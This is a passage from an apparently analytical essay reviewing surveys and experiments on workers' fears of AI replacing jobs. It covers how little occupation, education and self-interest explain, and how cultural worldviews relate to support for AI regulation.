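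Jacobs's gap is about the same size, and a gap of that size accounts for very little of the variation between people. Take two groups of equal size, in which 40% and 29% expect replacement, so that 34.5% expect it overall. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the variance of the answers is the share saying yes times the share saying no:

0.345 × 0.655 = 0.226

Each group's average is 0.055 away from the overall average, so the variance between the groups is 0.055², or 0.003. Dividing this by the total variance of 0.226 gives an R² of 0.013, which means group membership explains about 1% of the variance in people's answers. The groups in Jacobs's survey were not equal in size, but using their actual sizes gives almost the same result.

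R² is fairly low for yes-or-no answers unless nearly everyone in one group says yes and nearly everyone in the other says no. If 60% of one group and 20% of the other expected replacement, a huge gap for opinion research, R² would be only 0.17. An 11-point gap that explains 1% of the variance can matter in politics, because it means 110,000 extra worried people in every million.

Seniority and years of experience explain similarly little. In *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (2026), a survey of about 2,050 employees in Europe, North America and elsewhere, seniority accounted for 2% of the variance in how much people felt AI threatened their status. It accounted for 1% or less of the variance in three other perceived threats, such as the threat to their skills. Years of experience accounted for less than 1% of the variance in any of the four.

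### Why 2023 and 2026 look different

The simplest explanation is that the stakes changed. Pew published its poll in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, when many workers had hardly used a chatbot. Before then, people mostly associated automation with factories. In an older Gallup poll, 26% of blue-collar workers feared losing their jobs to new technology, compared with 19% of white-collar workers, the reverse of what Jacobs found.

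The best evidence of a real change comes from Gallup, which asked workers the same question in 2021 and in August 2023. The share of college-educated workers who worried that technology would make their job obsolete rose from 8% to 20%. Among workers without a degree, it stayed at about 24%. Language models had just begun to affect the work of the college-educated group, which accounted for nearly all the increase.

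Few workers have lost a job to AI so far. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) reports that about 3% of employed American adults had, based on a representative poll of 1,250. Between 2023 and 2026, 6% got a job that AI had created and 9% got a promotion linked to AI. The 3% figure is probably too low, because a poll of employed people misses anyone who lost a job and has not found another, but most of the worry must still be about the future.

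Another explanation is that the surveys asked different things. Pew asked workers to weigh help against harm, while Jacobs asked how likely replacement was. A programmer who earns more because of AI but thinks there's a fair chance it will replace her within ten years can tell Pew that it will help her more than hurt her and tell Jacobs that replacement is somewhat likely. Each survey would record only part of her view. Exposed workers often have more to gain as well as more to lose. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite research showing that high earners tend to work in occupations where AI could do many of the tasks but could also make the worker more productive.

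Question wording probably explains much of the difference. An American survey, probably from 2025, asked workers for an overall judgement and found no sign that white-collar workers were more worried than others about their own careers. But wording can't explain Gallup's trend, because Gallup's question stayed the same. The samples also differ. Pew polled American adults, Anthropic interviewed its own customers, and a quarter of Jacobs's respondents were in India. If Pew asked workers its 2023 question again, the result would show how much of the change is real.

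### One's own job and everyone else's

The Economic Innovation Group, an American policy organisation, surveyed more than 1,500 American workers for *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*. It asked for their overall judgement of AI's effect on workers in general and on their own careers. For workers in general, 42% called AI a threat to the availability or quality of jobs, 28% called it an opportunity and 24% expected little effect. For their own careers, 24% called it a threat, 31% called it an opportunity and 38% expected little effect.

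EIG then compared groups of workers. The table shows how much more likely each group was than other workers to see a threat, in percentage points.

| Group | Threat to jobs in general | Threat to own career |
|---|---|---|
| Does not use AI | 31 | 18 |
| Pessimistic about hard work, the job market or own career | 18 to 26 | 9 to 15 |
| Earns under $50,000 a year | 13 to 19 | 8 to 9 |
| Service worker | 13 to 19 | no clear difference |
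| Lives in a rural area | 13 to 19 | no clear difference |
| Woman | about 10 | no clear difference |
| Democrat | no clear difference | 8 to 9 |
| No bachelor's degree | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Aged 50 or over | no clear difference | no clear difference |

The pessimists in the second row are workers who said that America no longer values hard work, that good jobs are hard to find, or that they were dissatisfied with their own career. Workers with an unfavourable view of capitalism were also about 10 points more likely to see a threat to jobs in general.

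EIG used a Shapley decomposition to work out how much each set of predictors contributes to a regression's R². Predictors overlap (people who earn more also use AI more, for example), so the order in which they enter the regression affects how much each seems to explain. The method averages the results over every possible order. Suppose AI use alone gives an R² of 0.10, pay alone gives 0.08 and both together give 0.14. AI use adds 0.10 if it enters first and 0.06 if it enters second, an average of 0.08. Pay adds 0.08 or 0.04, an average of 0.06. The two averages add up to the full 0.14.

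By this method, EIG attributes 47% of worry about jobs in general to beliefs, 37% to AI use and about 16% to characteristics such as pay, sex and type of work. The figures for people's own careers are almost the same. EIG's statement that beliefs explain 47% "of worries about AI and the labor market" is easy to misread. The three shares add up to 100%, so they divide up only the variation that the regression explains, and most of the differences between people may be unexplained. If the full model had an R² of 0.15 (an invented figure), beliefs would account for about 7% of the variance.

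About a third of workers did not use AI, so the table's 31-point gap between users and non-users means that AI use explains roughly 9% of the variance in worry about jobs in general. The 18-point gap in worry about workers' own careers amounts to about 4% of the variance, while low pay explains at most about 1%. AI use is by far the strongest single predictor here, although people who already fear AI may avoid using it.

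EIG concludes that people's beliefs matter much more than who they are. That holds for the characteristics it measured, but they did not include exposure to AI. EIG recorded only whether people did white-collar, blue-collar or service work, so its survey can't show whether a paralegal worries more than a chemist. Some of the beliefs may also reflect a personal stake. A worker who thinks good jobs are hard to find expects to do badly if she loses hers, so the same risk of losing it is worse for her. It is equally plausible that some people are gloomy about work in general, and therefore about AI, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

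In EIG's survey, low-paid and service workers were the most worried about jobs in general, while Jacobs found that white-collar workers were the most worried about being replaced themselves. The two results are compatible because they concern different worries.

A hospital porter or a waiter can see that no chatbot will carry a patient or clear a table, so he will answer "unlikely" to Jacobs's question about his own job. EIG's question is about jobs in general, which he can't judge from his own tasks, so he relies on what he thinks of the economy and of the employers he has known. Low-paid workers have more reason to think that the gains from new technology go to someone else. They are also less likely to use AI, and people who don't use it are the most worried about jobs in general.

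Unlike the porter, an accountant has seen software do part of her work, so being replaced seems a real possibility to her. But she has also seen what the software gets wrong, and she may expect better work to replace the tasks she loses. She therefore worries more than the porter about her own job but less about other people's.

EIG's low-paid workers were also more worried about their own careers, by 8 to 9 points. They may expect office workers who lose their jobs to compete for theirs, and they have smaller savings to fall back on. EIG asked about career opportunities and job satisfaction, so its question covers this kind of harm. Jacobs compared white-collar workers with manual and service workers only on whether they expected to be replaced.

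Other American surveys also find that people worry more about jobs in general than about their own. Anthropic (2026) polled nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that 64% feared job losses from AI, the most common fear in every state. In Anthropic's survey of Claude users, people were more worried about their colleagues losing their jobs than about losing their own. They were especially worried about junior colleagues, and over a third thought there was more than a 60% chance that a junior colleague would be out of work within a year.

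EIG compares this to people's tendency to rate their own situation more highly than the economy. The pattern is partly logical, because if AI were going to eliminate one job in ten, every worker could correctly see a threat to jobs in general and still be right that their own was probably safe. The forecasts about junior colleagues are harder to defend. A 60% chance of losing a job within a year is far above the normal rate in any part of the labour market, even in a bad recession, so many of these respondents were probably expressing a strong feeling about junior jobs rather than estimating a probability.

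Jacobs found that workers in Britain and the United States thought AI would be worse for society than for themselves, while workers in Denmark and India thought the opposite. British people were especially pessimistic about their country's prospects, and just 14% expected ordinary citizens to benefit from AI's economic effects. In India, workers who used AI at work were more likely to think it would automate their own jobs and less likely to think it would harm society. So the gap between personal and societal worry depends a good deal on how people see their country.

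### What education stands for

Education, which researchers often use to predict economic worry, is a poor guide to personal stake because it reflects several things at once. Graduates are more exposed to language models, which should make them worry more. They also earn more, which gives them a financial cushion. HR Dive, a trade publication, reports that in the 2023 Gallup poll 17% of workers earning $100,000 or more feared their jobs would become obsolete, compared with 27% of those earning less. Graduates are also more likely to use AI (71%, compared with 64% of all workers, in EIG's survey), and people who use AI worry less. Graduates may also have different values and views of technology.

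Exposure raises graduates' worry, while money and familiarity with AI lower it. Survey results depend on which effect is stronger at the time and which technology people have in mind. In 2021, workers without a degree were three times as likely as graduates to fear obsolescence, but by 2023 the two groups were almost level. EIG found no difference between them on either of its questions.

Worry among graduates rose too fast for exposure alone to explain. Anthropic found that worry was 1.3 points higher for every 10 points of exposure, so a 12-point rise in worry would require graduates' exposure to rise 92 points in two years, on a scale that ends at 100. The 1.3-point figure probably understates the real effect, because Anthropic counted only people who brought the worry up themselves. But most of the rise probably came from graduates learning about a risk they had not thought about before.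 That is compatible with self-interest, which affects opinion more when people can see what they stand to lose.

Surveys in Latin America have usually found the same pattern that Gallup found among Americans in 2021. In *Will AI Take My Job?*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analyzed Latinobarómetro opinion surveys of 48,403 people in 16 countries between 2017 and 2023. People with less education were more afraid of losing their jobs to AI and robots, and the researchers call education the most consistent predictor of that fear.

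Even the most consistent predictor explained very little. The researchers used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one answer reduces uncertainty about another. Education scored 0.0117, and country of residence scored 0.0112. Given how the answers were spread, a perfect predictor would have scored about 1.2, so knowing a person's education removed about 1% of the uncertainty about their fear.

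In any single year, education scored even lower, between 0.0005 and 0.0050. Since the link is stronger across all the years than within any one of them, it must come largely from differences between the surveys. One obvious difference is the wording. The 2017 question was about the economy, and whether AI and robots would destroy more jobs than they created. In 2018 the question was whether robots would take the respondent's job or a relative's, and in 2020 and 2023 it was about the respondent's own job in ten years' time. The word "robots" may also matter, since it suggests a factory or a warehouse more than an office, and so a threat to people with less schooling.

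Researchers still need to control for education, but the meaning of its coefficient depends on what else is in the regression. If the regression also includes exposure, income and AI use, the education coefficient mostly reflects values and upbringing. If the regression leaves those variables out, the coefficient combines all of these influences, and it can shrink or disappear from one survey to the next even if people's values haven't changed.

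## Whether a personal stake changes what people want done

Comparing people in jobs exposed to AI with other workers can't isolate the effect of a personal stake, because the two groups also differ in schooling, pay and temperament. *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (Golin and Rauh, 2023) gives an example. A worker who finds new skills hard to learn has good reason to fear automation, and the same difficulty gives him a reason to want a generous welfare state even if automation never affects him.

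Survey experiments avoid this problem. Researchers give a randomly chosen group of respondents information about what AI or automation may do to jobs, give the rest neutral information or none, and then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment spreads slow learners, graduates and pessimists roughly equally across the groups, so any sizeable difference in the answers must come from the information. Most of these experiments measure support for policies, so they test the self-interest view's further claim that people who stand to lose want the government to protect them.

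### News about one's own kind of job

Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, gave one group of respondents information about how technology would affect people in routine, repetitive work, and another group information about how it would affect people in white-collar, cognitive work. A placebo group saw neither. The researchers compared the groups' support for regulation.

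The researchers predicted that news about AI and jobs would raise support for regulation whoever does those jobs, because people care about the country. They also predicted a larger increase when the news concerned the respondent's own type of work, because people care about themselves too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that news about routine work raises support by 3 points among lawyers and 8 points among payroll clerks. The 3 points would reflect concern for the country, called sociotropic concern, and the clerks' extra 5 points would reflect self-interest. News about cognitive work should then raise support more among lawyers than among clerks. Testing for this reversal guards against the possibility that clerks simply react more to everything.

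On average, the news had only a modest effect. But people who knew more about technology responded strongly to the AI news, in the way Heinrich and Witko had predicted.

This fits the finding by Chong and colleagues that people follow their own interest when their stake is clear. On this reading, self-interest can shape opinions, but most people don't know enough for it to affect theirs.

But Heinrich and Witko could not assign knowledge at random. People who know about technology probably also read more carefully, and respondents who skim the news won't react to it, whatever their interests. Magistro and colleagues had the same problem in an experiment on automation. Respondents who correctly worked out its costs and benefits were more sensitive to changes in prices and skilled jobs, but the researchers acknowledge that their test may have measured attention instead of knowledge. A better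 test would teach a random half of the sample about AI before showing everyone the news.

Even if knowledge is what matters, the result limits how much self-interest can explain at present. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States, Germany and Italy to choose between three descriptions of how language models work. Only 24% chose correctly, fewer than would be expected from random guessing.

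### News about the country's jobs

In *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, Ladreit (2022) had 2,977 Americans read a newspaper-style article about a food manufacturer that was laying off a fifth of its workers. In one version the company was replacing them with machines, and the other gave no reason for the layoffs. Respondents then gave their views on retraining, financial help for laid-off workers, taxes on firms, regulation of firms, tariffs and immigration.

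Learning that machines had caused the layoffs did not increase support for government intervention. It made people more likely to think the firm's decision was justified. It also made them more anxious about American jobs in general, but not about their own occupations.

The article did not change people's sense of their own risk, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether a personal stake changes policy views. The result is more of a problem for the sociotropic explanation, because people became more worried about the country's jobs and still wanted the same policies. Their policy views may not have changed because both groups had read about layoffs. About three-quarters of people who read the version that gave no cause for the layoffs already supported retraining and financial help, which left little room for an increase. Ladreit's design measures what automation adds to the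 effect of layoffs, not the effect of the layoffs themselves.

Battiston and colleagues tested the effect of political rhetoric on 11,418 respondents in late 2024. They randomly assigned people to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician, or no statement. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement, which warned of fewer jobs and worse working conditions, raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

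The politician's message had much less effect on which policies people chose. All three statements, including the optimistic one, increased support for regulation, redistribution and education by similarly small amounts. After the pessimistic statement, people were also 12 points more likely to mention job losses when giving their reasons, but some may just have been repeating what they had read.

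People also don't always do what they say they will on a survey. Almost 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition about AI, but only about 3% did so when Battiston and colleagues gave them a link. Reading a statement that was not pessimistic made people about 3 points less willing to sign.

Information can also reduce worry. In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) surveyed people in the United States and Germany and found that a majority saw digital technology as a major threat to employment, while a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. Telling people what research implied about automation, which Golin and Rauh summarise as no net loss of jobs, reduced these concerns. How people responded depended on their prior beliefs.

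### Telling workers their own risk

In spring 2022, Golin and Rauh asked 4,284 Americans aged 24 to 54 how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, because of automation, robots and AI within ten years. The average answer was about 35%. The researchers then told half the sample the average risk for their occupation and how it compared with their own guess, which was bad news for some and good news for others.

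The risk figure was only an average of other workers' guesses from a 2020 survey. Golin and Rauh told some people that it came from expert economists at Oxford and others that it came from people in similar jobs. The stated source made no clear difference to the results. The researchers did not claim that the figures were accurate forecasts, because they only needed figures that would change people's beliefs.

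The study combined answers about income tax, robot taxes, unemployment benefits, early retirement and universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) into a score measuring support for redistribution. Workers who learned that their risk was up to 50 points higher than they had thought scored 0.12 standard deviations higher than the comparison group. Those who learned that it was at least 50 points higher scored 0.34 standard deviations higher, and on average they wanted income tax to be 4 percentage points higher. Learning that their risk was lower than they had thought had no systematic effect on workers' scores.

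The effect of the news is much smaller than the link between fear and policy views in the same survey. Other things being equal, workers who were certain of losing their jobs scored 0.87 standard deviations higher on redistribution than those who saw no risk. News that was 100 points worse than expected raised the score by 0.22. Part of the gap could come from general pessimism, which makes people both fear automation and want more support.

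It could also come from people not fully believing the number. If workers moved their own estimate only a quarter of the way towards it (an invented figure), then 100 points of bad news would have changed their belief by 25 points. The effect of the belief itself would be

0.22 ÷ 0.25 = 0.88

standard deviations per 100 points, almost exactly the figure from the survey. Asking people again about their risk after giving them the news would show how much of the gap disbelief explains.

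The experiment did not make workers more likely to say they would retrain or change occupation, but bad news did make them more interested in joining a union. Whether workers plan to retrain may depend on what they learn about automation and how they learn it. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) cites an experiment by Lergetporer and colleagues in which workers underestimated how much of their occupation machines could do, then changed their training plans when they found out. Ladreit describes an earlier experiment by Zhang (2019), who told people their chance of losing their job to automation. The information corrected their views of the threat to American jobs but did not change their preferences on redistribution, immigration or trade.

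According to Battiston and colleagues, Anelli and colleagues (2025) showed workers a video of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for restrictive policies, such as AI regulation and an automation tax, but not support for traditional redistribution.

Self-interest could explain this pattern. In the earlier example, the worker's risk of losing her job rose from 5% to 15%, and an extra $5,000 in unemployment benefit was worth $750 a year to her. Preventing the rise in risk would be worth $4,000, the full fall in her expected income. If she thinks regulation would work, she has much more reason to want AI slowed down than to want better benefits.

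Golin and Rauh did not ask about restricting AI, so apart from supporting the robot tax, threatened workers could mostly ask only for compensation. In an experiment by Wu, which Ladreit also describes, news about automation increased demand to restrict companies' use of new technology. It had no average effect on support for limiting trade or immigration, though its effects differed between supporters of different parties. Studies that measure only support for redistribution may therefore miss much of how a personal stake changes policy views.

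### Choosing between policies

Grant, Green and Evans, in *New Technology, New Employment Threat?*, use surveys in Britain and the United States to compare two possible sources of demand for AI regulation. One is pocketbook concern, based on people's exposure to AI at work, and the other is sociotropic concern about what AI will do to the national economy, the labour market and democracy. Britain has the stronger tradition of government intervention, so a link that appeared in both countries would be hard to attribute to national political tradition. Including democracy also matters, because someone can want regulation to stop faked campaign videos without thinking about jobs.

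Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, provide evidence for the sociotropic side from seven countries, including those two. Among 14,239 people surveyed in December 2025, support for regulating AI was higher among those who saw AI as a risk to society, but it was unrelated to occupation. They suggest that concern about losing jobs is widely shared rather than concentrated in particular groups. Their survey is a weak test of whether occupation matters, because they sorted occupations into only four categories, which can hide large differences in exposure.

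They also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. This is one of the choices:

| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | People's safety against AI harms | Technological innovation in AI |
| Who writes the rules | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Where they apply | National level | International level |

A single choice can't show whether someone picked the first proposal because they care about safety, trust governments or prefer national rules. But each person made nine choices, and the proposals' features changed at random each time. Safety appeared with every combination of the other features, so comparing how often people chose proposals with and without it shows how much safety itself mattered.

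People chose proposals aimed at safety roughly 56% of the time and proposals aimed at innovation roughly 44%, a gap of about 12 percentage points. This understates the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. When the aims differed, the gap was about 21 points (12 ÷ 0.57), meaning people chose the safety proposal roughly 61% of the time. Who wrote the rules and where they applied mattered about a quarter as much.

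Fear of losing work probably isn't the main reason people favoured safety over innovation, because the preference was about as strong for AI in policing and warfare as for AI in the workplace. Managers and professionals with high education and income, whose jobs tend to be highly exposed to AI, favoured safety less strongly than other people. That may also be self-interest, since many of them stand to gain from AI. People who expected AI to make their own lives worse favoured safety more strongly, but this expectation, like perceived job threat, is itself an opinion about AI.

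Ehret (2022), in *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, weighed jobs against moral concerns. In 2019 he asked 932 people in five countries which of two algorithms the government should prohibit. The algorithms varied in whether they put people like the respondent at risk of unemployment, created jobs, took data without consent or discriminated, among other features. The table shows how much, in percentage points, each feature changed the chance that people would choose to prohibit an algorithm. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

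| | High unemployment risk | New jobs | Data taken without consent | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | +15 | −13 | +22 | +17 |
| United Kingdom | +11 | −14 | +14 | +10 |
| Chile | +11 | −9 | (−3) | +9 |
| China | +7 | −13 | (+9) | (+4) |
| India | +7 | (−7) | +8 | (+2) |

The Indian figure for unemployment is for a "somewhat high" risk. On average across the five countries, the risk of unemployment raised the chance of prohibition by about 10 points, and new jobs lowered it by about 11. The unemployment would have affected people like the respondent, while the new jobs would have gone to society as a whole. People therefore gave others' gains about as much weight as their own losses, which a purely selfish respondent would not do.

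Ehret also compared algorithms that were good or bad in several ways at once. In Germany and Britain, people were more likely than average to prohibit an algorithm with serious moral faults even if it created jobs and put none at risk. This algorithm took data without consent, discriminated, made choices between people and money, and was impossible to understand. Because it combined four moral faults with only two economic benefits, the comparison can't show that morality matters more to people than jobs. The samples were also small, and the Indian sample consisted mostly of educated urban men.

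Magistro and colleagues told people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States about a manufacturer that had introduced a new computer-based technology. In different versions of the story, the price of its product stayed the same or fell by 20% or 50%, and skilled jobs in AI and data stayed the same or grew in number. Some factory jobs disappeared in every version. People who understood the figures took lower prices into account when judging whether the decision to introduce the technology was fair. Respondents did not seem to care more about changes in factory jobs than about changes in skilled jobs.

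Neither respondents' own risk of automation nor their education affected how they judged these trade-offs. Telling them about the benefits of the firm's decision, rather than only its costs, made the decision seem fairer but barely affected their policy views. Across eight policies, from retraining to a tax on automation, average support changed by less than 0.07 points on a five-point scale.

### Weak interests or weak treatments

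The treatments that failed to change policy views mostly did little to change what people believed about their own jobs. Ladreit's article did not make people feel more personally at risk, and Magistro and colleagues described a factory where few respondents could imagine working. Golin and Rauh told people their personal risk and found larger effects when the news was worse. The videos of AI doing a worker's own task affected support for regulation. Ehret told people outright that an algorithm threatened people like them and found substantial effects in all five countries. Making the stake clearer would not have made this much difference if self-interest were too weak to matter.

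A few minutes of reading is also a poor substitute for months of watching AI take over part of one's work. Letting people use generative AI would be closer to that experience, but it would also make them more familiar with the technology. Experiments can also exaggerate effects, because researchers usually ask their questions right after the treatment, before people have forgotten it or heard the other side.

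Weak treatments can't explain all of these results. People came to the experiment by Magistro and colleagues with their own automation risk, and it did not affect their judgements. They may not have known their risk, since the researchers cite several studies that find little or no correlation between measured and perceived risk. Zhang's respondents did learn theirs, and their policy views stayed the same, but Zhang did not ask about the restrictions on technology, support for which was affected by the videos.

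Weak treatments therefore probably explain most of the null results, but a stronger treatment would not make self-interest the main source of policy views. Suppose that half of all workers received news as bad as the worst in Golin and Rauh's experiment, and that it raised their support for redistribution by 0.34 standard deviations, as it did in the experiment. Each half would then be 0.17 standard deviations from the overall average, and the news would account for 0.17², or about 3%, of the variance in support.

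## Whether worldview and party explain the worry

Personal stakes leave most of the variation in worry unexplained, and values may explain some of the rest. Two retired people on the same pension have no jobs for AI to take, but one may see AI as a triumph of free enterprise and the other as a way for a few companies to get richer at everyone else's expense.

### Danger as a dispute about society

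The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave this idea its best-known form in their 1982 book *Risk and Culture*. Their cultural theory of risk holds that arguments about danger are partly arguments about how people should live together. The Yale law professor Dan Kahan describes how it works in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*.

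The theory sorts ways of life along two dimensions, which Douglas called group and grid. Group is strong where people depend on one another and weak where they compete and look after themselves. Grid is high where rank, sex, age or family determines what a person may do, and low where anyone may take any role.

People then notice the dangers that discredit what they already dislike and overlook the dangers in what they admire. Pollution was the classic case. Individualists like commerce, so they tend to dismiss warnings about factory pollution because those warnings would justify restrictions on business. People who value hierarchy tend to dismiss them too, because the warnings imply that those in charge are incompetent. Egalitarians see industry as a source of unfair inequality, so they find the warnings easy to believe.

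The same reasoning suggests that individualists should not worry about AI but egalitarians should, because a few rich companies build it and it may replace workers. The prediction is less clear for people who value hierarchy. They might trust the authorities to manage AI, or fear that it will upset the established order.

Karl Dake, Wildavsky's doctoral student, made the first widely used scales for measuring worldviews, using surveys of people in San Francisco and Oakland. He scored hierarchy with items such as "I'm for my country, right or wrong", and egalitarianism with items such as "Racial injustice is a very serious problem in society today". A third scale measured individualism, and he later added a fourth for fatalism. Later researchers often found that people's answers to items on the same scale were only weakly correlated. A person could also score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism,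 and the theory makes no prediction for such a person.

Kahan and his collaborators replaced Dake's scales with two, each running between opposite values, so that everyone has one position on each. These are some of the statements people agree or disagree with:

| Scale | Agreement indicates | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism–communitarianism | Individualism | "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives." |
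| Individualism–communitarianism | Communitarianism | "It's society's responsibility to make sure everyone's basic needs are met." |
| Hierarchy–egalitarianism | Hierarchy | "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country." |
| Hierarchy–egalitarianism | Egalitarianism | "Discrimination against minorities is still a very serious problem in our society." |

In Kahan's version of the theory, which he calls cultural cognition, people judge risks in ways that fit the values of the groups they belong to. Douglas and Wildavsky had argued that people hold such beliefs because the beliefs support their way of life. Many social scientists distrust explanations like this because they seem to treat a group as having a mind of its own. Kahan instead looks for the cause in individual psychology.

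His best-known evidence concerns climate change. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Do people with higher levels of "science aptitude" see more risk* describes a survey of 1,500 American adults who took tests of scientific knowledge and numerical reasoning. In the sample as a whole, test scores were almost unrelated to concern about the climate. The correlation was −0.09, so scores accounted for less than 1% of the variance in concern. Less concerned people answered an average of 12.6 of the 22 questions correctly, and more concerned people answered 12.3.

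The pattern changed when the researchers separated people by worldview. Higher scores went with more concern among egalitarian communitarians, who were the most concerned group, and with less concern among hierarchical individualists, who were the least concerned. The people best equipped to understand the science were the most divided, so ignorance can't be the main cause of the division.

The survey can't show why this happens. Able people may be better at finding arguments for what their friends already believe, or may know more about what their side thinks. People can also lose friends by disagreeing with them about climate, while changing their own opinion would do nothing to the climate. Agreeing with friends would then be a kind of self-interest, but no exposure score could measure it.

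### How much worldviews explain

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that worldviews explain very little. *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* estimates that cultural theory explains about 5% of the variance in perceived risk. A rival approach, which predicts perceived risk from features of the hazard, such as how much people dread it, explained about 20%. The rival approach's earlier results had looked far better only because researchers averaged people's ratings of each hazard before analysing them. Averaging removes the differences between people, which a theory of who worries has to explain.

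Sjöberg (1998) argued the case further in *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception*, using a survey that combined cultural theory's items with other scales. He also estimated the reliability of Dake's American scales, a figure Dake had not reported.

Random error in a worldview scale shrinks R² as well as the slope. If half the variance in a scale were random error, its R² would show only about half of what the worldview really explains. Kahan's short scales score 0.76 and 0.84 on Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the items on a scale, where 1 is perfect, so random error should lower their R² much less.

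Kahan also thinks translating American items into Swedish was a poor test. A Swede may not attach the same meaning as an American to a complaint about "welfare cheats", and Kahan expects his own scales would do badly in translation too. In his view, researchers need to write new items for each country. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a weak result abroad can always be blamed on the questions.

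The Cultural Cognition Project reports that its worldview scales explain more of the variation in views on climate change than either party or ideology does. Researchers find an equally wide split by party only when they compare the most extreme partisans. That comparison makes the apolitical middle look united, although its members also divide along cultural lines.

Johnson and Swedlow (2020), in *Comparing cultural theory and cultural cognition theory survey measures to each other*, found that items from the older cultural theory tradition explained more of the variance in judged risk than Kahan's scales did, once they controlled for demographic differences. Neither set of items was consistently better at predicting whether a worldview would raise or lower someone's sense of risk.

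Sjöberg's 5% is small but several times the roughly 1% that Jacobs's occupational groups explain. The failure to predict direction is a bigger problem, and it recurs with AI.

### Four values and support for AI

*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough test of how worldviews relate to attitudes toward AI. In spring 2021, the researchers surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 students finishing a graduate AI course at Georgia Tech. Most of the students already worked in technology.

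They measured individualism and egalitarianism with items adapted from Kahan's. They also measured general risk aversion, meaning caution about everyday risks, and techno-scepticism, with items such as "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable". Respondents then said whether AI would benefit them, whether it would benefit society, whether it should be used, whether it should be "carefully managed", and whether the government should regulate it.

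The analysis used a structural equation model, a set of regressions estimated together. The model estimates each value from what its four items have in common, which removes much of the noise. It then uses the four values and demographic traits such as age and income to predict perceived benefit. It uses those same predictors, plus perceived benefit, to predict support for using, managing and regulating AI.

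This layout allows a value to affect support directly or by changing how much benefit a person sees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that techno-scepticism lowers perceived benefit by 0.4, that each unit of perceived benefit raises support for using AI by 0.5, and that techno-scepticism also lowers support directly by 0.2. The total effect is

−0.2 + (−0.4 × 0.5) = −0.4

with half of it passing through perceived benefit. For support for using AI, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues did find a roughly even split between the two routes.

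They then removed every path from the four values to the answers about AI and refitted the model. The table shows R² with and without those paths.

| Answer | With the four values | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| AI will benefit society | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| AI should be used | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| AI should be carefully managed | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Government should regulate AI | 0.20 | 0.08 |

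Adding the values to the model at least doubled the share of variance explained for every answer except whether AI should be used. The gain for that answer was tiny because both versions of the model included perceived benefit, which already accounted for most of the variance the model could explain.

These figures are much higher than Sjöberg's 5%, but they are inflated because the method removes noise that an ordinary regression leaves in, and because one of the four values, techno-scepticism, is hardly distinct from the opinions it predicts. Someone who agrees with "I am worried about where all this technology is leading" has nearly said that they worry about AI. It would be useful to know how much the other three values add to R² without techno-scepticism.

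Individualists were more favourable to AI, as they are to other technologies, and techno-sceptics were less favourable. Egalitarians were also more favourable, although cultural theory and research on other technologies would suggest the opposite. So were risk-averse people. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may have hoped that automated decisions would weaken unfair hierarchies. Another possibility is that some people agree with whatever a survey puts to them, which would raise their scores on individualism, egalitarianism and support for AI together. Removing the least attentive quarter of respondents changed little, but this doesn't rule out that possibility, because attentive people can also tend to agree with survey statements.

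Perceived benefit strongly predicted whether people wanted AI used, but hardly predicted whether they wanted it regulated. Removing the paths from perceived benefit lowered R² for regulation only from 0.20 to 0.19. This fits poorly with the self-interest view, under which people who stand to lose from AI should want the government to restrain it.

The demographic results help to explain why. Older and more conservative people saw less benefit in AI but were less keen on government regulation. People with higher incomes, analytical jobs or homes in cities saw more benefit and were keener on regulation. Thinking AI is useful is different from wanting the government to control it, and people's views on control depend heavily on what they think of government. People can also expect to gain from AI and still want rules for it.

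The survey took place more than a year before ChatGPT, when few people had seen AI do their work, so it may understate the role of personal stakes. Americans in the sample also did not significantly distinguish benefit to themselves from benefit to society, which suggests that many were reporting a single general impression of AI. The causal directions in the model are assumed, and a model in which liking AI makes people see benefits in it could fit the same answers equally well.

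The students supported using AI much more than the public did, by 1.17 points on a five-point scale, though the two groups were equally in favour of government regulation. Students who work in technology have a stake in thinking well of it. But they were also less techno-sceptical and more egalitarian than the public, and both traits were associated with support for AI. They were slightly less likely than the public to think that AI recommendation systems, a big business for their industry, were good for society. With only 425 students, the researchers couldn't fit the full model to this group, so they couldn't separate the effect of the students' stake in technology from that of their values.

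### American conservatives and the British right

At about the same time, American conservatives were warier of AI than liberals. Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, asked 400 people recruited online how comfortable they would be relying on AI. Social conservatives were less comfortable with AI that diagnoses diseases, AI that drives cars and AI in general. Conservatism alone explained 1% of the variance in comfort with AI for diagnosis, 4% for cars and 2% for AI in general.

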